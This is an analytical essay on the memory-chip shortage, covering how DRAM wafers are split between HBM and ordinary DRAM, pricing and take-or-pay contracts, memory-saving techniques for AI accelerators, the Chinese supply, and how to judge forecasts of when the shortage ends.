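If each lost phone would have had 6 GB of DRAM and each lost PC 16 GB, the 314 million phones and 69 million PCs lost since 2025 would have used about 3.0 billion GB. That is 5% of the roughly 61 billion GB of DRAM that the industry should make in 2027. The per-device figures are illustrative, and the one for phones is low because most of the lost phones are cheap. At a trade ratio of 3, the same wafers could yield 1.0 billion GB of HBM, enough for 2.4 million accelerators with 400 GB each.

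More than half of that decline had already happened by 2026. The further decline in 2027 frees about 1.3 billion GB of DRAM, enough for one million accelerators. These shouldn't be added to the 16 million, because TrendForce's forecast that HBM will take 30% of DRAM wafers already implies a smaller share for other DRAM. Some of the freed DRAM will also go into AI servers as ordinary memory.

Device makers can also put less memory in each product. iTiger's *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026* gives the example of a phone that goes from 12 GB to 8 GB at the same price. If the average phone sold in 2027 had 1 GB less, that would free almost a billion more gigabytes. But the average may not fall, because the phones that still sell are mostly expensive ones with more memory.

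Memory makers could still divert more DRAM from phones and PCs to AI. If the remaining phones average 8 GB and the remaining PCs 16 GB, they will use about 11 billion GB in 2027. Diverting another tenth of that would supply about 900,000 accelerators. The shift would take time, because a DRAM wafer needs about five months to become finished HBM and the maker needs enough tools to form the through-silicon vias.

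### When ordinary DRAM pays better than HBM

Higher prices for ordinary DRAM drive phone makers out of the market, but they also give memory makers less reason to produce HBM. The comparison that matters to a maker is revenue per wafer:

**HBM revenue per wafer ÷ DDR5 revenue per wafer = HBM price per bit ÷ DDR5 price per bit ÷ trade ratio**

At a trade ratio of 3, HBM has to sell for three times as much per bit as DDR5 to bring in the same revenue per wafer, and for somewhat more to cover the cost of stacking.

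I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* puts HBM3E's earlier price at four to five times that of server DDR5, so an HBM wafer earned roughly one and a half times as much as a DDR5 wafer. DDR5 prices then rose, and by mid-2026 HBM was selling at close to the same price as conventional DRAM, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*. If that means price per bit, an HBM wafer earned only about a third as much as a DDR5 wafer, because it yields about a third as many bits. The five-fold price gap that Tom's Hardware reported in August seems to reflect prices from a year earlier.

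HBM contracts for 2026 missed most of the increase in ordinary DRAM prices because makers usually set HBM prices once a year but renegotiate ordinary DRAM prices every quarter, as TrendForce explains. Buyers held plenty of stock when they negotiated those contracts, and TrendForce expected HBM prices to fall in 2026, according to I-Connect007's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*.

Micron's results show the change. Its Cloud Memory unit, which sells HBM along with other memory for large cloud companies, had a gross margin of 58% in the spring quarter of 2025, while the unit for phones and PCs had 24%. A year later, Micron (2026) reported 83% for the cloud unit and 87% for phones and PCs.

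TrendForce expected makers to shift wafers between HBM and ordinary DRAM depending on how the 2027 price talks went. SK hynix had already moved some HBM4 capacity to DDR5 and low-power DRAM in 2026, partly because of technical delays. Micron has chosen to be less flexible. Its managers told analysts in June that they want its share of the HBM market to match its share of the DRAM market over time, according to AllMind's transcript.

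### How 2027 HBM prices responded

The threat worked. Forecasts of the 2027 price rose throughout the negotiations:

| Date in 2026 | Forecaster | Rise in average HBM price in 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August | analysts cited in the Korean press | over 50% |
| August | UBS | about 79% |
| September | TrendForce | 121% |
| November | TrendForce | 122% |

The August figures come from TrendForce (2026), and the September figure comes from 东方财富网's *机构：上修2027年HBM价格展望 预估ASP年增达121%* (2026). Sean reports that in November TrendForce expected an average of $3.70 per gigabit, up from $1.67 in 2026.

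Part of the increase comes from a newer product mix. In October, TrendForce expected HBM3E to cost $2.30–2.50 per gigabit in 2027 and HBM4 to cost $3–5, compared with a 2026 average of $1.74 for all HBM (권, 2026, *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*). If HBM4 kept its 2026 share of 31% and HBM3E made up the rest, the midpoints of these ranges would give an average of about $2.90, so the average price would rise by two-thirds even without a change in mix.

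Prices also differ between makers. The brokerage Eugene Investment & Securities put Samsung's HBM4 at about $4 to the high $4s, while some of SK hynix's had reportedly reached only the low $3s. Neither company has confirmed these prices.

Even after its price doubles, HBM may earn less per wafer than DDR5. Suppose both cost $1.67 per gigabit in mid-2026. The average DRAM price then rose by about 20% in the third quarter. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives forecast increases for ordinary DRAM of 10–15% in the fourth quarter, then 5–10%, 3–8%, 0–5% and 0–5% in the four quarters of 2027. At the midpoints of these ranges, DDR5 would average about $2.57 per gigabit in 2027. HBM at $3.70 would then cost 1.4 times as much per bit, and at a trade ratio of 3 its wafers would earn about half as much as DDR5 wafers. This rough calculation fits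 Micron's remark that the new prices narrow the margin gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM, though they apparently don't close it.

Makers still have reasons to produce HBM. TrendForce points out that AI servers that use HBM also need large amounts of ordinary memory, so a maker that left accelerators short of HBM would hurt its other sales. A mass return to DDR5 would also lower its price. If HBM's share of wafers fell back from 30% to 22%, ordinary DRAM output would rise by 11%. If that lowered ordinary DRAM's price by 20% (an illustrative figure), makers would earn 11% less from it and lose HBM sales too. But each company would prefer its rivals to make the HBM, which helps explain why HBM's price had to rise so much.

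### Who can pay

The new HBM price raises the cost of memory in a 288 GB accelerator from roughly $3,800 to $8,500. The increase of about $4,700 equals 12% of an illustrative $40,000 selling price. Nvidia was reportedly planning to raise server prices by more than 15% in early 2027, so it could pass on the entire increase.

The cost may affect its customers more. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that DRAM and NAND account for 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will account for 68% in 2027, while total spending rises 50%. These figures imply that spending on memory more than doubles and spending on everything else, including logic dies, buildings and power, falls by 9%. Such a fall is hard to reconcile with the construction under way. Either the estimated memory share is too high, or cloud companies will have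 to spend more than TrendForce expects, or they will buy less memory.

There are small signs of the last of these. Micron said in September that, because supply was tight, memory per server was growing slightly more slowly than it had expected. High prices are supposed to curb demand in this way, but the effect so far is much smaller than in phones.

### What take-or-pay contracts commit

Under a take-or-pay contract, a customer must pay for an agreed volume whether or not it needs it. Micron calls its version a strategic customer agreement. The June figures below come from S&P Global (2026) and Earnings Whispers, and the September figures come from 鲍's *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%*.

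| | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreements signed | 16 | 26 |
| Contracted revenue | about $100 billion | about $150 billion |
| Deposits and other customer guarantees | $22 billion | $32 billion |
| Share of Micron's business through 2030 | roughly 20% of DRAM volume, a third of NAND volume | over 35% of revenue |

Four of the first 16 customers were very large, three were medium-sized and nine were smaller automotive companies. The seven agreements outside the car industry typically run for five years, from 2026 to the end of 2030, while the automotive agreements generally last three years. Some newer agreements extend into 2031. Fortune (2026) reports that a customer that backs out of its agreement doesn't get its money back.

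About three-quarters of the expected revenue under the agreements has a pricing formula, usually with a floor and a ceiling. The two sides regularly negotiate prices for the rest at market rates. As an illustration, a customer might commit to 100 million GB a year with a floor of $8 per GB and a ceiling of $16. If the market price is $20, the customer pays $16. If the market price drops to $5 and the customer needs only 60 million GB, it still owes $8 per GB on the full 100 million GB, or $800 million.

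The $150 billion commitment is small relative to Micron's forecast sales. S&P Global describes the earlier $100 billion as the minimum revenue that Micron can legally enforce. Micron forecast revenue of $61.5 billion for the quarter after September, so $150 billion is about seven months of sales at that rate. If sales stayed there through 2030, the 35% Micron expects from these customers would come to about $370 billion, and the enforceable minimum would cover only two-fifths of that. If memory prices collapsed, the contracts would limit the drop in Micron's revenue but not prevent it.

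Micron's customers have also committed to more than 75% of its 2027 output. This figure includes shorter deals, so it is higher than the share under multi-year agreements. Most of the company's current negotiations are about 2028.

Samsung also plans to put 60–70% of its capacity under binding multi-year agreements (Chen, *Samsung*, 2026). KB Securities estimates that long-term deals already cover about 80% of Samsung's 2027 memory output, but that figure comes secondhand from a gaming site (CriticalPixel, *Samsung 2027 Memory 80% Sold*, 2026). Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027 and says customers keep asking for more. SK hynix said on its third-quarter call that it had settled 2027 HBM volumes and prices with its main customers (권, *내년 HBM4 가격 두 배 전망⋯범용 D램·낸드는 고점*, 2026).

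### What contracts do for investment

Long contracts make building a fab less risky, because a buyer that has promised to pay until 2030 shares the risk of overbuilding. Micron's finance chief gave the contracts as a reason the company is spending more on new buildings. Those buildings won't produce wafers until 2028 at the earliest, so the contracts add almost nothing to supply in 2027.

Micron doesn't have to spend the deposits on factories, either. S&P Global notes that the cash is unrestricted, and Micron plans to return all its excess cash to shareholders over time. The $32 billion would cover more than half of its planned capital spending for fiscal 2027, but Micron generated about that much free cash in a single quarter. The deposits mainly give Micron assurance that its customers will stay.

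In *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026), IDC doubts that makers are expanding as fast as they can. It says they are managing supply and letting prices reflect scarcity "rather than racing to fill every wafer". Both views can be true at different dates, because cleanroom space limits makers in 2027 regardless of what they want, while supply in 2029 depends on what they choose to build now.

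### What happens to buyers without contracts

Contracts concentrate the shortage on buyers without them. Suppose makers can produce 100 units of memory and buyers want 120. Buyers with contracts want 75 units and get all of them. The others want 45 and get 25, so their fill rate, the share of requested volume delivered, is 56%. If production falls by 5 units, their fill rate drops to 44%, while contract buyers still get all 75. These numbers are illustrative, though the contracted 75% of output is close to Micron's committed share.

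The same arithmetic makes open-market prices more volatile, because a quarter of the output, instead of all of it, has to absorb any small change in supply or demand. TechInsights expects long-term agreements to moderate swings in DRAM prices. That may be right for the average price, but not for a small buyer that has to buy whatever is left.

In June 2026, US trade associations, including those of carmakers, medical device makers and telecommunications companies, urged the Trump administration to address the shortage, according to CSIS. A carmaker needs little memory compared with a cloud company, but it can't sell a car that lacks a chip. One way for carmakers to secure memory is to sign agreements with suppliers, like the nine automotive agreements at Micron.

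For accelerators, contracts limit further reallocation. Once a memory maker has promised most of its 2027 output, a chip designer that wants more HBM has to buy out another customer or wait for 2028. A new chip company with a good design but no memory contract may be unable to ship its chips.

### Less memory in each accelerator

Chip designers can respond within a product generation by using shorter HBM stacks. Until mid-2026, Nvidia planned to use twelve-layer HBM4E in Rubin Ultra. Since then it has been considering three cheaper options as well, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027, Prompting NVIDIA to Lower HBM* (2026).

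In June TrendForce put the planned capacity at 384 GB per GPU, far below the roughly 1,000 GB that Nvidia first announced. Part of the difference may come from counting one large package as two GPUs. If a GPU has eight stacks, 384 GB means 4 GB per HBM4E die, compared with 3 GB for HBM4. The options then work out as follows:

| Stack | HBM per GPU | GPUs per million GB | Bandwidth, TB a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
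| HBM4E, 12 layers | 384 GB | 2,600 | 29–33 |
| HBM4, 12 layers | 288 GB | 3,500 | 23–25 |
| HBM4E, 8 layers | 256 GB | 3,900 | 29–33 |
| HBM4, 8 layers | 192 GB | 5,200 | 23–25 |

The number of layers determines how many GPUs a given amount of memory can supply, and the HBM generation determines the speed. TrendForce says Nvidia cares most about speed and would cut layers if it had to save memory. Eight-layer HBM4E would fit that preference if HBM4E passes its tests on time. The table holds the number of bits fixed, but switching generations would also change how many bits each wafer yields.

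If Rubin Ultra uses a tenth of the HBM in working packages in 2027 (an illustrative share), cutting its memory from 384 GB to 256 GB per package would raise the number built from 1.7 million to 2.5 million. The effect on average memory per package matters more. With Rubin Ultra at 384 GB or less, AMD's MI455X is the only main design with more than 400 GB, which is another reason to expect an average below 400 GB in 2027. If the average falls far enough, packaging becomes the limit instead of memory.

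Google, Amazon and others could also reduce memory, since TrendForce reports that several cloud companies are considering less HBM for their own future chips. That would reverse a recent trend, as in June TrendForce still expected custom AI chips to go from 96 or 192 GB to 216 or 288 GB during 2026.

Cloud companies and server makers reduced the DDR5 in their machines in the first half of 2026, and Nvidia decided to halve the low-power DRAM in its Vera Rubin modules. If the earlier maximum was 750 GB per GPU, Nvidia's change removes 375 GB from each. That saves up to 2.7 billion GB across the 7.2 million Rubin-class accelerators in the 2027 estimate, nearly as much memory as the decline of 380 million phones and PCs since 2025 saves.

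### Other places to keep the data

Some chips avoid HBM by keeping a model in SRAM, a fast memory built into the logic die. SRAM takes up much more silicon per bit than DRAM. The first chip from the start-up Groq had 230 megabytes of SRAM, so holding a model with 60 GB of weights would take about 260 of these chips. Cerebras, another start-up, makes a single chip from a whole wafer, and even that holds only 44 GB.

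SRAM chips suit services that need very fast answers and can spread the hardware cost over many users. Nvidia took over most of Groq's business in late 2025, and 권 reports that analysts expect Samsung to produce more of Groq's SRAM chips. Those wafers don't come from TSMC, which helps while TSMC is short of capacity. But SRAM chips store so little data that they are more likely to work alongside accelerators with HBM than to replace them.

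Flash memory is slower than DRAM but much cheaper per bit. A data centre can move the KV cache of an idle conversation to flash drives and load it back when the user returns, which leaves more HBM for active users. Micron sold nearly $10 billion of data-centre drives in the quarter to early September 2026, more than ten times as much as a year earlier, and named cache storage as one of the growing uses. Flash is too slow to hold the cache while the model is producing text, because the chip has to read the whole cache for each token. NAND flash is also in short supply.

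### Smaller caches and shorter numbers

Software can save far more memory than hardware changes, and much sooner. These results are from 2025 and 2026:

| Work | Method | Reported saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (2025) | stores most weights in about 4 bits | a model with 117 billion parameters fits in 80 GB, instead of about 234 GB at 16 bits |
| Moonshot AI's *Kimi Linear* (2025) | replaces most attention layers with ones whose memory use doesn't grow with length | up to 75% less KV cache |
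| Google's *TurboQuant* (2025) | compresses each number in the cache to 3.5 bits | about 78% less KV cache than at 16 bits, with no loss of quality in its tests |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | compresses groups of earlier tokens | about 90% less KV cache than DeepSeek V3.2 at a million tokens |

The savings don't simply multiply. An already compressed cache contains less redundancy, so rounding its numbers further is more likely to make the model's answers worse. Developers have to train some of these methods into a model from the start, but they can add cache compression to an existing model within weeks.

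In the earlier GB200 example, with 60 GB of weights and a 4 GB cache for each user, the chip served 33 users and produced about 1,400 tokens a second. If each user's cache shrinks by 75% to 1 GB, the chip can serve 132 users and produce about 5,500 tokens a second. With the same 1 GB cache, a chip with half the HBM and the same bandwidth could serve 36 users and produce about 3,000. A smaller cache and shorter HBM stacks therefore work well together, at least until arithmetic becomes the limit.

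### Whether savings reduce demand

Lower memory use per token doesn't have to reduce total memory demand, because cheaper tokens lead people to use more of them. The outcome depends on how strongly use responds to price. If a method halves the memory needed per token, the price of a token falls by half, and use grows by a factor of 2 to the power *e*, then total memory demand changes by a factor of:

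**2^(e − 1)**

Demand falls by 29% if *e* is 0.5 and rises by 41% if *e* is 1.5. Both values are illustrative, and the formula overstates the effect on price because memory is only part of the cost of a token.

The evidence so far favours the higher value. TrendForce (2026) observed in May that AI agents turn one request into a continuous cycle of requests, and that the cache grows in proportion to context length. In Epoch AI's example, one user's cache takes 0.28 GB at 8,000 tokens and about 4.5 GB at 128,000, so longer prompts alone can cancel a 90% saving.

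Chip designers' purchases also suggest that they don't expect better software to leave them with too much memory. The first three savings in the table were public in 2025, and the designers still bought all of Samsung's HBM for 2027 at about twice the price. They could be wrong, since a contract signed in October can't reflect a method published the following spring. But as long as HBM limits the number of accelerators, even a large saving would first let buyers serve users they now turn away, and would reduce their orders only after that.

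### CXMT and the separate Chinese supply

With 9% of DRAM revenue, CXMT is the only new DRAM maker large enough to affect the world market by 2027, mostly through ordinary DRAM. Each phone or PC maker that buys from CXMT frees wafers at Samsung, SK hynix and Micron for other uses, so CXMT can indirectly raise the supply of Western accelerators even though it sells no HBM to the companies that make them.

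CXMT is much further behind in HBM. It has been developing HBM3, which is two generations older than HBM4. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (SemiAnalysis, 2025) estimated that CXMT could make about 2 million stacks in 2026. At 16 GB each, that is 32 million GB, equal to 0.7% of the 4.5 billion GB of HBM that the three large makers should ship that year.

US export controls slow CXMT and cut its Chinese customers off from other suppliers. Since December 2024, US rules have restricted sales of HBM to China, including Korean HBM made with American technology. The rules cover HBM above a certain bandwidth per square millimetre, which every stack in production at the time exceeded. The US also restricts the tools that CXMT needs to make advanced DRAM. TrendForce's *2026 Global HBM Market Forecast* says equipment restrictions are holding back Chinese makers' investment, and IDC expects the restrictions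 to keep limiting Chinese access to newer nodes.

The world has two separate HBM supplies. An estimate based on Samsung, SK hynix and Micron covers accelerators such as Nvidia's and Google's, while an estimate of Huawei's output has to start from CXMT, old stocks and any HBM that gets around export controls. Combining the two supplies would barely raise the world total, but it would hide how scarce memory is in China.

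### How far HBM limits Huawei

Huawei has relied on foreign memory bought before the controls. SemiAnalysis estimated that China had obtained a total of 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators at eight stacks each. CXMT's 2 million stacks would supply another 250,000 a year. A 910C does roughly 80% as much arithmetic as an H100, so 250,000 of them equal about 200,000 H100s. The memory-based estimate for the whole world in 2026 is equivalent to 42 million H100s.

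If CXMT doubled its HBM output in 2027 (an illustrative assumption) and the stocks had run out, Huawei could make 500,000 such chips, equivalent to 400,000 H100s. That would be 0.5% of the 80 million H100-equivalents estimated for the rest of the world.

Published estimates are somewhat higher but show the same decline relative to Nvidia:

| Estimate | Year | Huawei's AI computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
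| --- | --- | --- |
| McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations | 2025 | 5% |
| McGuire | 2026 | 4% |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | under 4% |
| McGuire | 2027 | 2% |
| Epoch AI, without foreign memory | 2028 | about 1% |

*China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire 2025) came out nine months before Epoch AI's estimates, so their agreement on 2026 is encouraging. A reasonable range for Huawei's share in 2027 is 1–4%. Huawei would reach the top of that range only if it kept finding foreign memory or if CXMT raised its yields much faster than expected. Much of the decline in Huawei's share comes from Nvidia's growth, so the share can halve even in a year when Huawei makes more chips.

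Huawei is also designing around the shortage. In September 2025 it announced two kinds of its own HBM for the Ascend 950 series, one with 128 GB at 1.6 TB a second and a faster one with 144 GB at 4 TB a second. The slower kind is meant for processing prompts, which needs little bandwidth, so that the faster kind can be saved for generating text. Even the faster kind has less than a fifth of Rubin's bandwidth, and Huawei still needs a factory that can make the DRAM dies in large numbers.

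## How to judge forecasts of when the shortage ends

Hardly anyone who follows the memory market expects DRAM to become plentiful before the end of 2027. Forecasts for 2028 to 2030 differ widely, partly because forecasters disagree about AI spending and partly because they define the end of a shortage differently.

### Who expects what

The companies that sell memory forecast the latest end to the shortage. Swain (2026) reports Micron's current view in *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*, and Ganglani (2026) reports SK hynix's in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. Chen and Wang report Samsung's statements from July and October. Team Group, a Taiwanese memory module maker, gave its forecast to Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*.

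Market researchers and brokers mostly expect the market to turn earlier. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) describes the scenarios TrendForce published on 27 November. EconoTimes reports Counterpoint's forecast, Chiang reports Sigmaintell's, and TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028* reports the forecast of the brokerage GF Securities.

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Forecast |
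| --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung | July | worse in 2027 than in 2026, lasting through 2028 |
| Samsung | October | lasting for years despite rising investment |
| SK hynix | October | could last through 2030 |
| Micron | October | "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, no visible return to balance |
| Team Group | November | worst until mid-2027, balance unlikely before late 2028 |
| Sigmaintell | September | gap narrows significantly in 2027, possible market pullback in 2029 |
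| Counterpoint | November | prices stabilise around mid-2027 |
| TrendForce | November | ordinary DRAM prices first fall in early 2028, or in late 2027 if server purchases weaken |
| GF Securities | December | DRAM price halves in 2028, from $16 to $8 per GB |

The makers are forecasting when supply will match demand, while TrendForce is forecasting when prices will start to fall. Both could be right, although Morales (2026) sets them in opposition in *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*. If prices rise by the midpoints of the increases TrendForce expected in mid-November, ordinary DRAM will cost 19% more at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. Prices would then have to fall 16% just to return to the end-2026 level, which buyers already find painful. GF Securities' forecast is harder to reconcile with SK hynix's, since prices rarely halve while supply is still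 short.

Some analysts expect both a very tight 2027 and a weaker 2028. Goldman Sachs thinks 2027 could bring the tightest DRAM supply in fifteen years, but urges caution about 2028 and has sharply cut its price targets for Samsung and SK hynix shares, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026).

Like the makers, Team Group has a reason to predict a long shortage, because rising prices increase the value of the chips it holds. Hewlett Packard Enterprise buys memory for its servers, so it doesn't have that motive. It also thinks the shortage may persist through the second half of 2028 and has reported lead times above 40 weeks, according to EconoTimes. That makes a shortage lasting into 2028 more believable, though a server maker may also want to attribute late deliveries to an outside cause.

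### What "60% of demand" means

Mujtaba's *Memory Makers Will Only Meet 60% of DRAM Demand Through 2027* takes its widely repeated figure from Nikkei Asia, which reported that the top US and South Korean suppliers are raising output at a pace that will meet about 60% of demand. The figure seems to mean that buyers will get 60% of the memory they want.

The growth rates in the same article suggest otherwise. Production would have to grow 12% a year to satisfy demand, and Counterpoint expects it to grow 7.5%, which is 62.5% of the required rate. The 60% is therefore almost certainly the share of the required *growth* that makers plan to deliver, not the share of demand they will meet.

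The two readings lead to very different shortages. If supply and demand both start at 100, and supply grows 7.5% a year while demand grows 12%, then after two years supply is 115.6 and demand is 125.4, so makers meet 92% of demand. If they met only 90% of demand at the start, they would meet 83% after two years.

The 7.5% also looks more like growth in wafers than in bits. Micron expects the industry's bit shipments to grow by low-20s percent in 2027, and even the more cautious estimates are in the teens. Comparing wafer growth with bit demand would exaggerate the shortage further, because it leaves out the extra bits per wafer that new nodes provide.

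### Why buyers ask for more than they need

Kota Nosaka, president of Micron Memory Japan, gave an actual fill rate in November 2026, when he said customers were receiving about 50% of the DRAM they requested. But customers who expect to get half of what they request have a reason to request twice as much, so the figure may overstate the shortage.

Suppose two cloud companies each need 100 units of memory, but makers have only 150 units, which they divide in proportion to orders.

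| | A orders | B orders | Fill rate | A receives | B receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both order what they need | 100 | 100 | 75% | 75 | 75 |
| A doubles its order | 200 | 100 | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| Both double their orders | 200 | 200 | 37.5% | 75 | 75 |

When both companies double their orders, the fill rate halves, and each receives the same amount as if both had ordered honestly. Neither can safely go back to ordering 100, because it would get only 50 while the other company's order stayed doubled.

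An estimator can correct for this with a simple formula:

**share of real need met = fill rate × orders ÷ real need**

If Micron's customers order 1.5 times what they need (another illustrative figure), a 50% fill rate covers 75% of their need. They may get the rest from Samsung or SK hynix, since a customer can place the same order with all three makers and cancel whatever it doesn't want.

There is good evidence that buyers have been stockpiling. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* mentions reports of hoarding by street traders and major manufacturers, in markets from Shenzhen to California. In March 2026, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* described server buyers' inventory strategies as aggressive. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of the demand comes from duplicate orders.

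Take-or-pay contracts make false orders expensive, so most of the exaggeration is probably in orders outside them. Consistent with this, GeekRadar reports that in late 2026 some Chinese cloud companies cut planned purchases of server DRAM that their long-term agreements didn't cover. North American companies took much of the freed supply, so at least some of the unmet demand for DRAM was real.

### A shortage at what price

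The amount of unmet demand depends on the price, which forecasters usually don't state. Suppose makers can produce 100 units, and buyers want 150 units at $8 per GB but only 100 at $16. Makers would meet 67% of demand at $8 and all of it at $16. A forecaster could therefore report a shortage or no shortage for the same factories and customers, depending on the price assumed.

The amount of memory that buyers "need" changes. Since the first half of 2026, for example, cloud companies and server makers have moved some machines from 96 and 128 GB memory modules to 32 and 64 GB ones, as Swain reports from TrendForce. A company that does this may get everything it orders and still want twice as much memory at the old price. Phone and PC makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford by July, according to DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026).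 When they order less, the fill rate improves even if wafer output stays the same.

Forecasts would be much easier to compare if they included a price. "Contract prices will be back below their end-2025 level by the end of 2028" can be checked, but a forecaster can defend "the shortage will last until 2030" as long as some customer would buy more at a lower price.

### How fast supply would have to catch up

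The size of the gap determines how much faster supply has to grow than demand. If makers meet a share *f* of demand today and the gap is to close in *n* years, the formula is:

**extra growth per year = (1 ÷ f)^(1/n) − 1**

The table gives the result for several illustrative starting points.

| Share of demand met today | Closed in 2 years | Closed in 3 years | Closed in 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
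| 50% | 41% | 26% | 15% |
| 60% | 29% | 19% | 11% |
| 75% | 15% | 10% | 6% |
| 90% | 5% | 4% | 2% |

If makers met only 60% of demand, supply would have to grow about 19% a year faster than demand to close the gap in three years. With demand growing 20% a year, supply would have to grow 42% a year (1.20 × 1.19, before rounding). No construction schedule supports that, so a reader who reads the 60% as the share of demand met will find a shortage lasting into the 2030s reasonable. If makers met 90% of demand, supply growth of 24% a year would close the gap in the same time, and that is only slightly above Micron's forecast for the industry.

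### What slower AI spending would do

Demand growth matters as much as the starting gap, and it can change much faster than supply. In an illustrative market, makers supply 100 units in 2027 and buyers want 115 at current prices, 60 for AI servers and 55 for everything else. Supply then grows 20% a year, and demand outside AI grows 5%.

| Yearly change in AI demand | Supply as a share of demand, 2028 | Supply as a share of demand, 2029 |
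| --- | --- | --- |
| +30% | 88% | 89% |
| +10% | 97% | 108% |
| none | 102% | 119% |
| −20% | 113% | 145% |

If AI demand grows 30% a year, there is still a shortage in 2030. The shortage ends in 2029 if demand grows 10% a year, and in 2028 if demand doesn't grow. Because supply keeps growing, a slowdown in AI spending is enough to end the shortage, even without a collapse.

A small change in buyers' plans can also cause a large drop in orders. A company that uses one unit of memory a week and has ten weeks of excess stock might decide to use up the excess over half a year. It would then buy 16 units in that period instead of 26, a drop of 38%, even though its servers use as much memory as before. TrendForce's weaker scenario for late 2027 assumes that buyers throughout the supply chain reduce their stocks in this way.

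Cloud companies are still planning to spend more. In August, TrendForce expected the largest ones to raise capital spending 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, although much of that pays for higher memory prices rather than more memory. By November, TrendForce thought buyers had become more cautious about 2027 and 2028. 第一财经 reports TrendForce's reasons, which are that US policy may slow data centre construction, Nvidia may change how it helps finance smaller cloud companies, and international tensions affect where advanced chips can go.

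Investors have worried about this for longer. SK hynix's shares lost just over half their value between mid-2026 and late October, even though the company reported record profits. Ganglani reports a Bank of Korea estimate that South Korea's exports could fall up to $100 billion short of earlier forecasts if large US technology companies cut their infrastructure spending.

Lower prices would soften the fall by letting buyers take more memory. A cloud company with a fixed memory budget can buy twice as many bits if the price halves, and phone makers could put back the memory they have taken out. In earlier cycles, this effect came only after prices had fallen a long way.

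### The last two cycles

DRAM went through two full cycles between 2016 and 2023. The table shows approximate contract prices for an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, which was then a standard product for PCs.

| | 2016–2019 | 2021–2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prices rose | mid-2016 to September 2018 | January to September 2021 |
| Highest price | $8.20 | $4.10 |
| Prices fell | for about a year | for about two years |
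| Lowest price | $2.80 | $1.30 |
| Size of the fall | 66% | 68% |

Cloud companies built up stocks during the shortage of 2017 and 2018, then cut their orders while they used them up. In October 2018, a month after the peak, Samsung expected earnings to be weak in the first quarter of 2019 and to strengthen afterwards as the memory market improved. Contract prices kept falling well into the summer.

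The next boom depended more on PCs and phones, which sold well during the pandemic. When those sales dropped in 2022, memory makers misjudged their own sales even three months ahead. Micron forecast revenue of about $7.2 billion for its summer quarter and took in $6.6 billion. By the first quarter of 2023, the industry had 31 weeks of memory in stock, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*.

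Makers then cut production, and prices recovered before the excess stock was gone. By March 2024, contract prices had risen by double-digit percentages for two quarters in a row while makers' inventories were still above normal, according to Asia Business Daily's *In Q4 Last Year, Decline Compared to Q1 Increase*. But contract prices were falling again in early 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Passive Buyer Strategies Drive DRAM Contract Prices Down Across the Board*. Cloud companies were already spending heavily on AI by then, so a boom in AI spending doesn't guarantee high DRAM prices.

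In TrendForce's main scenario, contract prices rise or hold steady for ten quarters, from the third quarter of 2025 through the end of 2027. The rise that ended in 2018 lasted about nine quarters. A shortage that kept prices from falling until the end of 2030 would last 22 quarters, more than twice as long. Two cycles are too few to rule that out, but the shortage SK hynix forecasts would have no recent precedent.

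### How forecasters missed this shortage

Independent researchers don't have the sellers' conflict of interest, but their record is hardly better. In July 2025, TrendForce predicted in its *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) that contract prices would likely decline in the first half of 2026. In September, it still expected them to fall from early 2026. Instead, memory prices rose more than 300% between the second half of 2025 and early 2026, according to an economist TrendForce quotes.

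The July forecast correctly predicted that supply would grow much more slowly. It was wrong about demand because it predicted that tariffs would discourage consumers and that companies would spend cautiously. Supply forecasts generally deserve more trust than demand forecasts, since analysts can count cleanrooms two years before they open, while customers can change their orders within weeks.

Memory makers underestimated the shortage too. In December 2025, Micron expected tight conditions to last beyond 2026. Six months later it expected them to last beyond 2027 and told investors it had no clear view of when supply would catch up, as Fortune reports. A forecaster that revises its date this way has learned something about demand, but the new date is no more certain than the old one.

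### The case that this cycle is different

Fortune argues that AI has severely distorted the memory industry's boom-and-bust cycle but may not have ended it, because more money doesn't get cleanrooms built any sooner. This is a good argument for a long shortage, but slow construction also explains why gluts happen. Several makers respond to 2026 prices at once by starting plants that open in 2028 and 2029, without knowing what demand will be. The longer construction takes, the more capacity they can start building before the first new plants lower prices.

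In *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, Counterpoint research director Hwang (2026) expects 2028 to be the turning point because a wave of new production sites will begin to increase output. Hwang made that forecast in March, when other analysts were already predicting a shortage through 2030.

TechInsights argues in *The Chip Insider® AI semiconductors HBM Memory market* that memory is becoming less cyclical because most HBM isn't a commodity. Customers test each maker's HBM for a particular accelerator and agree prices for a year, so they can't switch suppliers as easily as they can with DDR5. But makers can still switch wafers between HBM and DDR5. Around the start of 2025, they moved some HBM capacity back to DDR5, which increased the supply of DDR5 while its price was falling. At a trade ratio of 3, the capacity used to make one bit of HBM can make three bits of DDR5, so a fall in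 AI demand could make a glut of ordinary DRAM worse.

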